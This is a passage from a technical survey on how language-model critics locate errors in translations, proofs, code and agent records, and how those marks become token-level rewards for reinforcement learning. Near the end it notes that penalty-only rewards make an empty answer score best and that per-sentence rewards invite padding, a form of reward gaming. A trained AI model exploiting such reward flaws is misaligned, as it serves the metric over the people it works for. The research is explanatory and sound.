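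Long texts also contain errors that have no single location. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1 mini to check each translation three times: against the source for meaning, on its own for language, and across the whole document for consistent names and terms. If a name appears in two forms, the model must decide in the last check which form is wrong and mark it everywhere. This check found few errors, and the system left some of them out of its span results because it could not assign them a position. The researchers attribute this to the model's unreliability over long texts.

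*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes an entry in another 2026 competition, on translation into Arabic dialects. It reports that missed errors and marks that matched no human span were both much more common than matched spans with the wrong category. A consensus of eleven systems scored 0.490, no better than the entry's 0.498. A consensus chooses only among the spans that its members propose, so it can't recover an error that all of them missed.

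Agreement among the models was also not a reliable sign that a span was right. Given one span that matched a human's and one that didn't, choosing the one with more agreement would identify the matching span 70 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers considered that too weak for filtering. Widening the spans raised the score by 0.009 under the competition's scoring rule and by only 0.002 under the one Perrella and colleagues recommend.

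### Errors that the annotators left unmarked

In every score so far, a model's span counts as wrong if no human marked the same place. But human annotators leave many errors unmarked, so a span counted as wrong may be correct. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators mark errors in translations that WMT's annotators had already covered using ESA. The translators' spans covered 90% of the errors in the WMT annotations, while the WMT annotations covered only 21% of the errors the translators marked.

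Scored against the WMT annotations, these translators' marks would have had a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 21%, for an F1 of roughly 0.34. Most of what the best available annotators marked would have counted as false positives.

Two automatic systems in the same study, XCOMET-XXL and a prompted GPT-4o, covered 33 to 44% of the translators' errors, more than the WMT annotators did. This suggests that many of the spans that count against a model in a WMT-style test are real errors. It doesn't show that the systems are better annotators, because coverage rises with the amount of text a system marks.

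The WMT25 scores fit this explanation. Perrella and colleagues found that the competing systems had an average precision of 21.6% on the MQM data but only 10.2% on the ESA data, while their recall was slightly higher on ESA. Annotators using ESA are known to mark fewer errors, which would leave more of a system's correct spans without a match. The two datasets also cover different languages, which could explain some of the difference.

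The direct test would be to have experts judge only the spans that the model marked and the human annotators did not. Kasner and colleagues' manual check comes closest, but they sampled from all of the models' spans and judged them themselves. In the annotations they judged correct, about half of the marked text had not been marked by the human annotators under any category. Some of that is disagreement over boundaries, and some must be errors that the annotators missed. Riley and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement from a second round of human annotation to errors missed in the first.

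A span marked by a model but not by human annotators can be a real error, a nitpick or a hallucinated critique, and all three affect the agreement score in the same way. The translators in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* used a severity scale whose lowest level is for "negligible or arguable" errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which tests automatic evaluators on annotations of this kind, leaves that level out.

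The human figures are no more reliable as a benchmark for models. In the Apple study's own collection of translated web pages, two rounds of human annotation agreed no better than chance on the quality of English–Hindi and English–Thai translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed far more with one round than with the other. The researchers took this as a sign that one round was faulty and suggested using models to find such rounds.

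## Tests of locating errors in reasoning, code and agent records

A proof, a program or an agent's attempt at a task can fail because of one wrong step that spoils everything after it, whereas a translation usually contains several separate errors, and annotators often mark different ones. To test critics on long solutions and agent records, researchers have experts mark where each one first goes wrong, and then check whether the critic finds the same place.

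### Detecting, locating and explaining an error

*ProcessBench* includes a model's solution to the following problem: find the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. In shortened form, it runs:

| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. |
| 1 | 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°. |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°). |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. |

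The mistake in step 2 leads to an answer of 28 instead of 152. The easiest task for a critic is to say that the solution is wrong, which it can do by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers. It is harder to identify step 2 as the source of the error. The hardest task is to explain that step 2 is wrong because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ.

Comparing final answers isn't enough to tell whether a solution contains an error, even though this is the easiest task. In the hardest quarter of *ProcessBench*, which uses olympiad problems, experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer.

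A critic can also name the right step without understanding the mistake. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic correctly faulted step 2 of a problem about handshakes, but its correction gave a total of 22 instead of 12. In that study, a critic gets credit only if its correction also leads to a valid solution.

*AdvancedMathBench* is stricter about explanations, counting a reported error only if the critic identifies the same step as the experts and gives essentially the same reason. Counting reasons as well as verdicts lowered the tested models' scores by an average of 9 points out of 100.

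### Flaws that experts wrote or marked

Most tests of this kind cover only mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains flawed solutions from several fields, and experts contributed in different ways.

- For 319 medical exam questions, chosen because GPT-4 got most of them wrong, clinicians described what was wrong with GPT-4's reasoning. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each.
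- For graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions and experts, mostly with PhDs, revised 165 of them. The experts' instructions were to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, but to leave one clear first error.
- For law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language), specialists reviewed model-written arguments sentence by sentence.

The other two sets use errors that GPT-4 planted in mathematics and science solutions, and GPT-4's arguments about whether Python programs were correct. The final version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), reports how often the best model identified the flaw that the experts had described:

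| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | – |
| Mathematics and science with planted errors | 87% | – |
| Arguments about Python programs | 77% | 60% |
| US law | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The experts' scores are hard to interpret because the medical figure comes from a single clinician, and two experts can describe different real flaws in the same argument. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, which could favour some styles of explanation.

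On the science questions, GPT-4o distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the flaw. The ranking also depended on the subject. The Claude models did well at finding flaws in legal arguments, while o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly, although the legal set contains only 40 arguments. The order of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini reversed between coding and science. A critic chosen for its score in one field could therefore do poorly in another.

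Recchia and colleagues built these sets partly for experiments in which a weaker judge relies on a stronger model's criticism, but the scores don't involve such a judge. A critique that matches the experts' description may still fail to convince a rater, or may be no more convincing than a false critique. Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant was usually right, but when it was wrong, its reasoning often misled people.

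### Step-by-step mathematics

*ProcessBench* has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads. Twelve older open models wrote the solutions, and annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The score combines two shares:

```
score = 2ab / (a + b)
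```

Here *a* is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts, and *b* is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step. A critic that accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it scores zero. (The paper calls this F1, but it isn't the F1 used for translation spans.)

On *ProcessBench* in 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Newer models score no higher. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2024 because the prompt was different. But a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 83.0 after training on human step labels. It is very unlikely to be nearly as good a critic as Fable 5.1, so *ProcessBench* probably no longer distinguishes between strong critics.

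*Hard2Verify* is harder, mainly because stronger models wrote its solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent olympiad problems, and specialists labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of their solutions. The labelling took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake.

The critics labelled every step, and the paper derives both an overall verdict and a first wrong step from those labels. It publishes only averages, but they are enough to work out the separate shares:

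| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions with the right first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 77% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 98% | 47% | 20% |

GPT-5 detected nearly all of the flawed solutions, but it placed the first error at the wrong step in about a quarter of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 40%.

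The prompt also affects how well models locate errors. When the researchers asked only for the number of the first wrong step, GPT-5's combined score fell from 75.7 to 69.7 and Gemini's from 62.8 to 52.5. Stronger models seem to benefit from having to consider each step, while some weaker ones did better with the direct question. More reasoning also helped, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 brief checks by gpt-oss-20B didn't help.

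Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested 2026 models on *Hard2Verify*, but only on the overall verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5% across correct and flawed solutions, compared with 89.7% for GPT-5 in the original study. The small critic trained on human step labels scored 63.1%, so this test still separates it from the strongest models.

Barkallah and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. Finding most of the wrong steps is easier than finding the first one. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on that step, steps 4 to 10 all count as wrong. A critic that objects only from step 5 onwards finds six of the seven wrong steps, or 86%, but misses the first error.

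Different models find different errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made a test of 200 proofs and used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, instead of human experts to label them. A model wrote each step both in words and in Lean's language, and the first step that Lean rejected was labelled as the first error. Four leading models each took the test once. All four labelled every step correctly in 128 proofs, and all four made a mistake in 26. In the other 46, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong. Some of these differences will be chance, but a second critic could probably locate some errors that the first misplaces or misses.

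### Programs and agent records

The Python set in *FindTheFlaws* directly tests explanations of code. It contains 648 short competition programs, half of them with a bug that GPT-4 inserted and then failed to detect. GPT-4 also wrote arguments for and against each program's correctness, and two programmers looked for problems in both. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. Some of GPT-4's prompts had told it which conclusion to argue for, so this is not the rate for an ordinary critic.

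Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons were also the hardest to criticize. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them, and a human programmer in 26%. A second model that checks a critic's comments faces much the same task whenever the critic rejects bad code for the wrong reason. The programs are short and self-contained, so the test doesn't cover bugs caused by interactions between files in a large project.

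An agent's record mixes the model's reasoning with its actions and the output of other software. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people annotate errors in 148 long records, using error categories developed for agents. In May 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11%.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) uses two stages to find the first error in the records of agents that operate a phone. Gemini Flash 3.0 reads ten screenshots at a time, along with the agent's actions, and lists possible errors. It then checks each one against what the screen showed afterwards and selects one as the first error. On 666 steps from six agents, 90.8% of the steps it reported were real errors, but it found only 50.8% of the errors.

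The low recall was partly deliberate. The researchers wanted the error locations as starting points for experiments on recovery, so they preferred losing an example to starting an experiment in the wrong place. A rater who relied on the same system to find failures would miss about half of them. These figures can't be compared with the 11% on *TRAIL* because the records and scoring differ.

### Errors that have no single place

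A critic may give the wrong location because the error could reasonably have several. One of the proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected for training tries to show that, for every number *N*, some *n* larger than *N* divides the sum of the *k*-th powers of its own divisors:

| Step | What the proof does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes an arbitrary *N* | Correct |
| 2 | Tries *n* = 1, whose only divisor is 1 | Correct |
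| 3 | Notes that it must show 1 > *N* and that 1 divides the sum | Correct |
| 4 | Tries to show 1 > *N* | Incorrect |
| 5 | Shows that 1 divides the sum, which is 1 | Incorrect |

The proof fails because 1 is not larger than every *N*. The bad decision comes at step 2, but trying a value does not assert anything false, and the choice causes no problem until step 4, which requires the value to be larger than *N*. The test would mark a critic wrong for answering 2, even though that is the choice the writer needs to change. Step 5 is true by itself and counts as incorrect only because it comes after the failure.

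Errors of omission are harder to locate because there is no wrong text to mark. *AdvancedMathBench* includes a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The experts put this fatal error at step 9, where the proof draws its conclusion, though the missing argument could have gone anywhere before that.

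The experts also recorded a minor error at step 5, where the proof mixes up two sign conventions. This doesn't affect the argument, which only needs the curvature to be constant. A test that asked for the earliest error would presumably accept step 5 and reject step 9, penalizing a critic that found the reason the proof fails. *AdvancedMathBench* therefore has its experts record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it.

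Critics sometimes miss omissions. One 19-step proof in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test has to produce two numbers at which a certain sum is zero, but it ends by defining a symbol and never produces them. Lean's label puts the error at step 19, although the definition in that step is itself correct. All four leading models accepted every step. In *Hard2Verify*, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a proof step in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases but left one out.

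Checking each step in turn is a poor way to find incomplete arguments like these, because the error isn't in any one step. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 accepted invalid proofs 112 times, and 25 of those proofs had structural errors, which are mostly gaps in the overall argument. In its own failed proofs, it made such errors only 2 times out of 94.

### When another step is just as defensible

Even a single label from a formal checker can be doubtful. Another proof in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test concerns any 1,985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. The proof must show that four of them have a product that is a perfect fourth power, and it starts by pairing numbers whose product is a square. Step 5 gives a lower bound of (1,985 − 512)/2 on the number of such pairs. Step 6 then lists the square roots of the products, with one pair for each root, and assumes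 that the list has as many roots as there are pairs.

Lean rejected step 5, so the test labels it the first error. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked step 6 as the first error, which the test counts as wrong. But step 5 looks sound as ordinary mathematics. There are 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents, so whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern and form a pair. Step 6 does have a gap, because two pairs can have the same root. For example, 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The models' answer therefore seems better than the label, whatever produced it.

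This case may not be rare. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge 60 steps with the two most common types of mathematical error, without showing it the labels. It considered 26 of them sound.

Human experts also have trouble locating errors. In the hardest quarter of *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions, even though they had reference solutions. In the science set of *FindTheFlaws*, o3's account of the first error matched the experts' only 78.5% of the time, even when it was shown the correct solution alongside the flawed one.

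Labels also differ in when they treat a missing justification as an error. *ProcessBench* counts one only if it affects the solution's validity, while the labels from Lean mark the first unjustified step. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a critic on the Lean labels, the number of *ProcessBench* solutions in which it flagged a step before the labeled error rose from 158 to 379. They suspect that the critic had learned the stricter standard, although its training data also changed over that period.

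*ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of its solutions because no three of five annotators agreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the solutions whose first error is hardest to locate, which a critic must also handle in ordinary use.

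## Turning marked errors into rewards for tokens and spans

Once a critic has marked the errors in an answer, software can penalize the marked words instead of lowering the score of the whole answer. Researchers call this a dense reward because it attaches to individual tokens, spans or steps. They still have to choose how large the penalty for an error should be and which tokens should receive it, and the results depend heavily on both choices.

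### From a marked span to a training signal

The software finds the passage that the critic quoted and identifies the policy's tokens that cover it. It then looks up a weight for the error's severity. The usual MQM weights are 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. One convention applies the whole penalty at the span's last token, so the penalty doesn't grow with the span's length.

A second cost keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because a policy that chases reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The reward for the token at position *t* is then:

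```
r(t) = − (weights of spans ending at t) − β · log( p(t) / p₀(t) )
```

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability the policy gave the token it chose, and *p₀*(*t*) is the probability the starting model gives the same token. The constant β sets the strength of the second penalty. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.11. Wu and colleagues used a reward of this form in 2023, but they scored every clause or sentence instead of penalizing marked spans.

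A token also affects what comes after it. The training algorithm therefore adds up the token's own reward and all later ones, and this sum is the token's return. (Many algorithms discount later rewards, but the example below does not.)

Suppose that in a ten-token answer, tokens 4 and 5 contain a major error and token 9 a minor one. Leaving out the drift penalty, the returns are:

| Token | Reward | Return | Return with a single final score of −6 |
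|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 4 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 5 | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The dense reward no longer penalizes tokens 6 to 10 for the major error. It still penalizes tokens 1 to 3, which contain no errors, because they come before both errors.

To handle this, PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the return from each point in the answer. Reinforcement learning papers often call this model a critic, but it doesn't write critiques. A token's advantage is its return minus the value model's prediction just before the policy chose that token. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

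Suppose the policy makes the major error in 40% of its answers to this prompt and the minor error, independently, in 50%. A good value model then predicts a return of −2.5 before each of the first four tokens. For answers that begin with the same three tokens, the possible results are:

| Errors | Share of answers | Return of tokens 1 to 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | −6 | −3.5 |
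| Major only | 20% | −5 | −2.5 |
| Minor only | 30% | −1 | +1.5 |
| Neither | 30% | 0 | +2.5 |

The average advantage is zero, so updates to tokens that had no effect on the reward cancel out over many answers. The update from any one answer, though, still makes those tokens more or less likely.

The value model can also reduce the blame placed on tokens that come before an error in the same answer. When the policy chooses the wrong token 4, the major error becomes certain and the predicted return falls from −2.5 to −5.5. Token 4 is blamed for that drop of 3, while tokens 1 to 3 get no blame because they leave the prediction unchanged. But PPO normally blends this step-by-step calculation with the full return, so with the blending constant at 0.95, a common setting, token 3 still gets an advantage of about −3.2.

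A perfect value model would make the same corrections from a single final score, since its prediction would fall by the same amount at token 4. Dense rewards help because real value models are imperfect. A dense reward applies the penalty one token after the mistake begins, whereas a value model trained only on final scores has to learn from many answers which early tokens tend to precede a bad result.

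GRPO has no value model, and recent systems built on it often don't sum later rewards either. They adjust only the marked tokens' credit, so tokens 1 to 3 get no extra penalty for the errors. But an earlier token that led to an error gets no extra penalty either. In the failed proof that tried *n* = 1, for example, such a system would penalize the step where the proof broke down but not the earlier choice that caused the failure.

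### The first dense rewards for text

An early experiment by Wu and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding a model for avoiding toxic language. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and an automatic scorer called Perspective rated the toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence.

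For example, if toxicity goes from 0.1 to 0.6 to 0.5 over three sentences, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. These add up to −0.5, while the single reward is +0.5. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so both policies were trained toward the same goal and differed only in when they received the reward. The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 after training with the sentence rewards.

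Wu and colleagues had people mark errors in long answers to questions. Because annotators seldom agreed on exact boundaries, they trained one reward model to judge each clause for relevance and another to judge each sentence for factual errors. A third scored the whole answer for missing information. Raters preferred answers from the model trained on these rewards to those from ordinary RLHF in 30.5% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary RLHF answers in 24.5%. The test had only 200 questions, so that difference could easily be due to chance, but the preferred model's answers also contained fewer errors of each marked kind.

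Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, replaced the human annotators with a prompted language model. In one task, reducing toxicity, GPT-3.5 identified toxic spans, and each token in them received a small reward or penalty in addition to the usual score at the end. The most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.133, compared with 0.218 for PPO with the final score alone. The method also worked when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 served as both policy and critic.

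Translation offered a ready supply of critics that mark severity as well as location. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used xCOMET, a trained model that marks error spans as minor, major or critical. They gave every word in a span the same reward and tried several sets of weights on English–French translation. The last column shows COMET22, an automatic quality score:

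| Weights | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | 86.0 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| Right or wrong | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| Graded penalties | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |
| MQM reversed | +25 | +5 | +1 | 0 | 82.2 |
| Graded rewards | +8 | +4 | +2 | +1 | 87.2 |

The MQM weights that evaluators use to score translations didn't help training. Only the graded rewards did, and they are positive even for a critical error. Ramos and colleagues attribute the success to gradual steps between the levels, but the graded penalties also double at each level and didn't help. The position of the widest gap may be part of the explanation. In the graded rewards it lies between a correct word and a minor error, while in the graded penalties it lies between major and critical errors. Critical errors are presumably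 rare in the output of a good translation model, so a large penalty for them would seldom matter. Other factors must also be involved, because the reversed MQM weights gave the worst result even though their widest gap is also between correct words and minor errors.

One measure, character overlap with a human translation, worsened from 67.6 to about 60 under all five sets of weights, but stayed at 67.6 when the policy was trained with sentence-level scores. The drop appeared in both directions between English and French but not between English and German, and the researchers offer only a tentative explanation.

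### Text2Grad

In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to write a critique of an answer and then quote the answer's good and poor spans. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. For each answer, it reasoned step by step, wrote a paragraph on the strengths and weaknesses, and quoted spans that the paragraph supported. For summaries, it could quote at most two spans of each kind.

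During training, software finds each quoted span in the answer by matching its characters, then converts it into the policy's tokens. Every token in a good span gets +1, every token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0. After adding the drift penalty, PPO computes returns and advantages as in the example above. The critique affects the reward only by shaping which spans the critic chooses.

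The policies were Llama models of the same size. The researchers compared Text2Grad with PPO using a single score and with a version of Text2Grad whose annotator quoted spans without reasoning first:

| Task | Starting model | PPO, single score | Text2Grad, no reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (word overlap with human summaries) | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
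| Short programs (share that pass the tests) | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions (AlpacaEval, scored by a model) | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

The programming result is the most convincing because it comes from running tests, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment. It also shows that marking spans is not enough by itself, since without the reasoning, Text2Grad made the policy worse at programming than it was before training.

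Wang and colleagues also varied the reward for summaries:

| Reward | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Labels on most tokens, chosen one by one | 0.196 |
| Spans, with nouns and verbs counting five times as much as other words | 0.237 |
| Spans, with earlier tokens counting more | 0.253 |
| Spans marked by people, equal weights | 0.286 |
| Spans marked by the critic, equal weights | 0.291 |

When the annotator labelled tokens one by one, it marked about 70% of them, including many function words such as "the", and training brought almost no improvement. The two alternative weightings used sensible rules but lowered the score by more than Text2Grad's lead over PPO, so a developer could mark the right spans and still do worse than with a single score. Another dense method in the same study, which judged each sentence or block of code as correct or incorrect, also did worse than the single score on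 summaries and programs.

On general questions, GPT-4o had also marked only 46% of the tokens that the critic marked as poor, and the critic found 22% of GPT-4o's poor tokens. For programs, the figures were 84% and 71%. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a wrong mark pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while a missed error leaves the tokens without a signal. Training still improved the answers to general questions, which suggests that PPO can tolerate many misplaced marks if they are right on average.

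They also give a mathematical reason for placing rewards early. With PPO's usual settings, each step back through the answer multiplies a reward's influence by about 0.95. A final score reaches a token 20 places earlier at about 36% of its strength, and one 300 places earlier at less than a millionth. But the calculation ignores what the value model has learned, and a good value model would pass information about the final score back to earlier tokens.

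Each training step took only 9 to 11% longer than with PPO, and GPT-4o's annotations for all three tasks cost $73.

### Rewards for claims and reasoning steps

Work since mid-2025 mostly uses units that a separate checker can judge, such as a factual claim or a step in a calculation. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's reasoning into claims and records which tokens each one came from. A small verifier compares each claim with source passages and gives it a score *r* from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported).

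The verifier can be wrong, so the method also estimates how far to trust each score. It removes the source sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence, and the claim gets a low reliability weight *w*. The advantage for the claim's tokens mixes the whole answer's advantage *A* with the verdict on the claim:

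```
claim advantage = (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|
```

Suppose a model reaches the right final answer, with *A* = 1, but makes a false claim on the way, with *r* = −0.8. If *w* is 0.8, the claim's tokens get 0.2 − 0.64 = −0.44, so training makes the false claim less likely while still encouraging the rest of the answer. If *w* is only 0.2, the tokens get 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, so a doubtful verdict reduces their credit but leaves it positive.

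On four tests of factual accuracy, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 25.4 with FARCA and 23.2 with rewards for only correct answers and format. It also improved from 53.2 to 63.2 on a mathematics test, a larger gain than on any of the factual tests, even though its mathematics training used the ordinary method. So some of FARCA's advantage probably comes from something other than the rewards for claims.

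In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) prompted a large model to act as a critic and list every wrong step in a math solution. Each token starts with 2 points if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and loses 1 point if it belongs to a wrong step. A wrong step in a successful solution therefore still scores higher (+1) than a sound step in a failed one (0). The critic reads each solution four times, and one version of the method penalizes a step only if the critic marks it wrong in at least half of the readings.

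That version raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four mathematics tests to 34.8%, compared with 31.2% for rewards based only on the final answer. The model trained on final-answer rewards had started at 31.3%, so it gained nothing from reinforcement learning. On a small Llama model, a single reading by the critic gave a slightly lower score than no critic (20.6% compared with 21.6%), while majority voting raised the score to 23.7%.

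A method can locate an error without giving it a separate reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that identified the first wrong step and used it to calculate the share of correct steps. The method then turned this share into a single score at the end of the solution, so the wrong step received the same credit as the correct steps before it.

Other systems rely less on the critic's judgement. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers coding and other agents, has a judge model pick out a segment that may have decided the outcome. The system then reruns the agent from that point to see how much the segment mattered. If the judge picks an unimportant segment, the new runs should show little difference, so the mistake mostly wastes computing time. But the decisive segment gets no extra credit if the judge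 overlooks it.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) locates errors without asking a model to mark them. In one example, the policy writes a database query that runs but selects the wrong column. The policy then computes the probability of each token in the query twice, once with the feedback from running the query and once without. The tokens whose probabilities differ most, mainly those in the column name, receive most of the penalty.

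A developer can also use marked spans without assigning rewards. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, the model rewrites the passages that an annotator disliked, one at a time from left to right. Each rewrite produces a pair of answers that differ in one place, and the model learns to prefer the later version. Training on these pairs worked better than training on people's choices between two whole answers.

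### Testing the value of location

A dense reward can beat a single score because its critic knows more, even if the location of the marks contributes nothing. A fair test has to give two policies the same critic's judgements, once added up into a single score and once placed on the relevant tokens. Two of these studies did that, Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment and Ramos and colleagues' translation experiment. A third tested a smaller difference in location:

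| Study | Finer placement | Coarser placement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Each sentence | Whole text | Toxicity 0.081, compared with 0.130 |
| Ramos and colleagues | Marked words | Whole translation | COMET22 higher by 0.15 to 2.25 points in seven comparisons |
| Xie, Zheng and colleagues | Tokens of each claim | Whole sentence | Factual accuracy 25.4, compared with 24.4 |

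The toxicity experiment gives the strongest evidence, because the totals matched and the researchers averaged three training runs. But the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the scorer was a toxicity classifier that didn't explain its judgements.

In the table's translation results, much of the apparent benefit of locating errors may come from the choice of weights. The single score seems to have used the standard MQM weights, while the token rewards used the graded ones. When the token rewards also used MQM weights, the English–French score was 85.97, no better than the 86.08 from the single score.

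Cao and colleagues tried a different control, in which they rewarded about the same share of tokens but chose them at random. Training then went no better than with the final score alone. This shows that the critic's judgements mattered, but not that their location within a text did. With random placement, a toxic text would receive about as many rewards as a harmless one, so the rewards also no longer indicated which texts were worse. Shuffling the rewards within each text would have kept that information and tested location alone.

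Text2Grad's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locating errors either. Its PPO baseline used a separate reward model trained on preferences between answers or, for programs, on test results, so the gains could come from what Text2Grad's critic learned from GPT-4o's critiques. CAPO's comparison had a similar problem. Its single-score baseline used a model's verdict on the whole solution, while CAPO combined a check of the final answer with the critic's list of wrong steps.

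### Misplaced marks and missing content

Critics often mark roughly the right place with the wrong boundaries. When the reward arrives at the end of a span and the algorithm sums later rewards, the effect depends on whether the marked span ends too early or too late. In the ten-token example, suppose the critic extends the major error to token 7. Tokens 6 and 7 are then also penalized for it, but tokens 4 and 5, which contain the error, still get their full penalty. If the critic marks tokens 2 and 3 instead, the penalty comes before the error. The returns of tokens 4 and 5 rise from −6 to −1, so the error goes mostly unpenalized.

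Placing the penalty at the end of the sentence, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids the second problem because the penalty always comes after the wrong words. But it also penalizes correct words in the same sentence. FARCA's comparison of claims with sentences suggests that smaller units are worth using when the software can locate them reliably. FARCA matched 98.3% of claims to their source tokens, but some of those matches may have the wrong boundaries.

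When a summary omits something, there is no token to penalize. In one of Text2Grad's published examples, a summary of a new author's post is criticized for omitting the author's worry about rejection. But the critic has to quote words from the summary, and the spans it marks as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training therefore penalizes phrases the summary includes, which may make room for the missing point but doesn't indicate what that point is.

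Omissions in code can be easier to link to a specific span. Text2Grad's critic found fault with a program that was supposed to test whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The program never joined them, and the critic marked the loop that read only the first string. Rewriting that loop was a reasonable way to add the missing check.

For prose, the alternative is to reward coverage separately. Wu and colleagues' third reward model scored the whole answer for completeness. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question and rewards the policy for including them as well as for making true claims. Both methods can discourage omissions, but neither ties the penalty for an omission to a particular token or span.

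### Shorter answers, padding and what the critic overlooks

If marked errors only subtract from the reward, an empty answer gets 0, the highest score possible. Paying for every sound sentence removes this problem but encourages the policy to write more of them. Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment shows both effects. They varied the weight of the relevance reward, which penalizes digressions, and kept the other two weights fixed:

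| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

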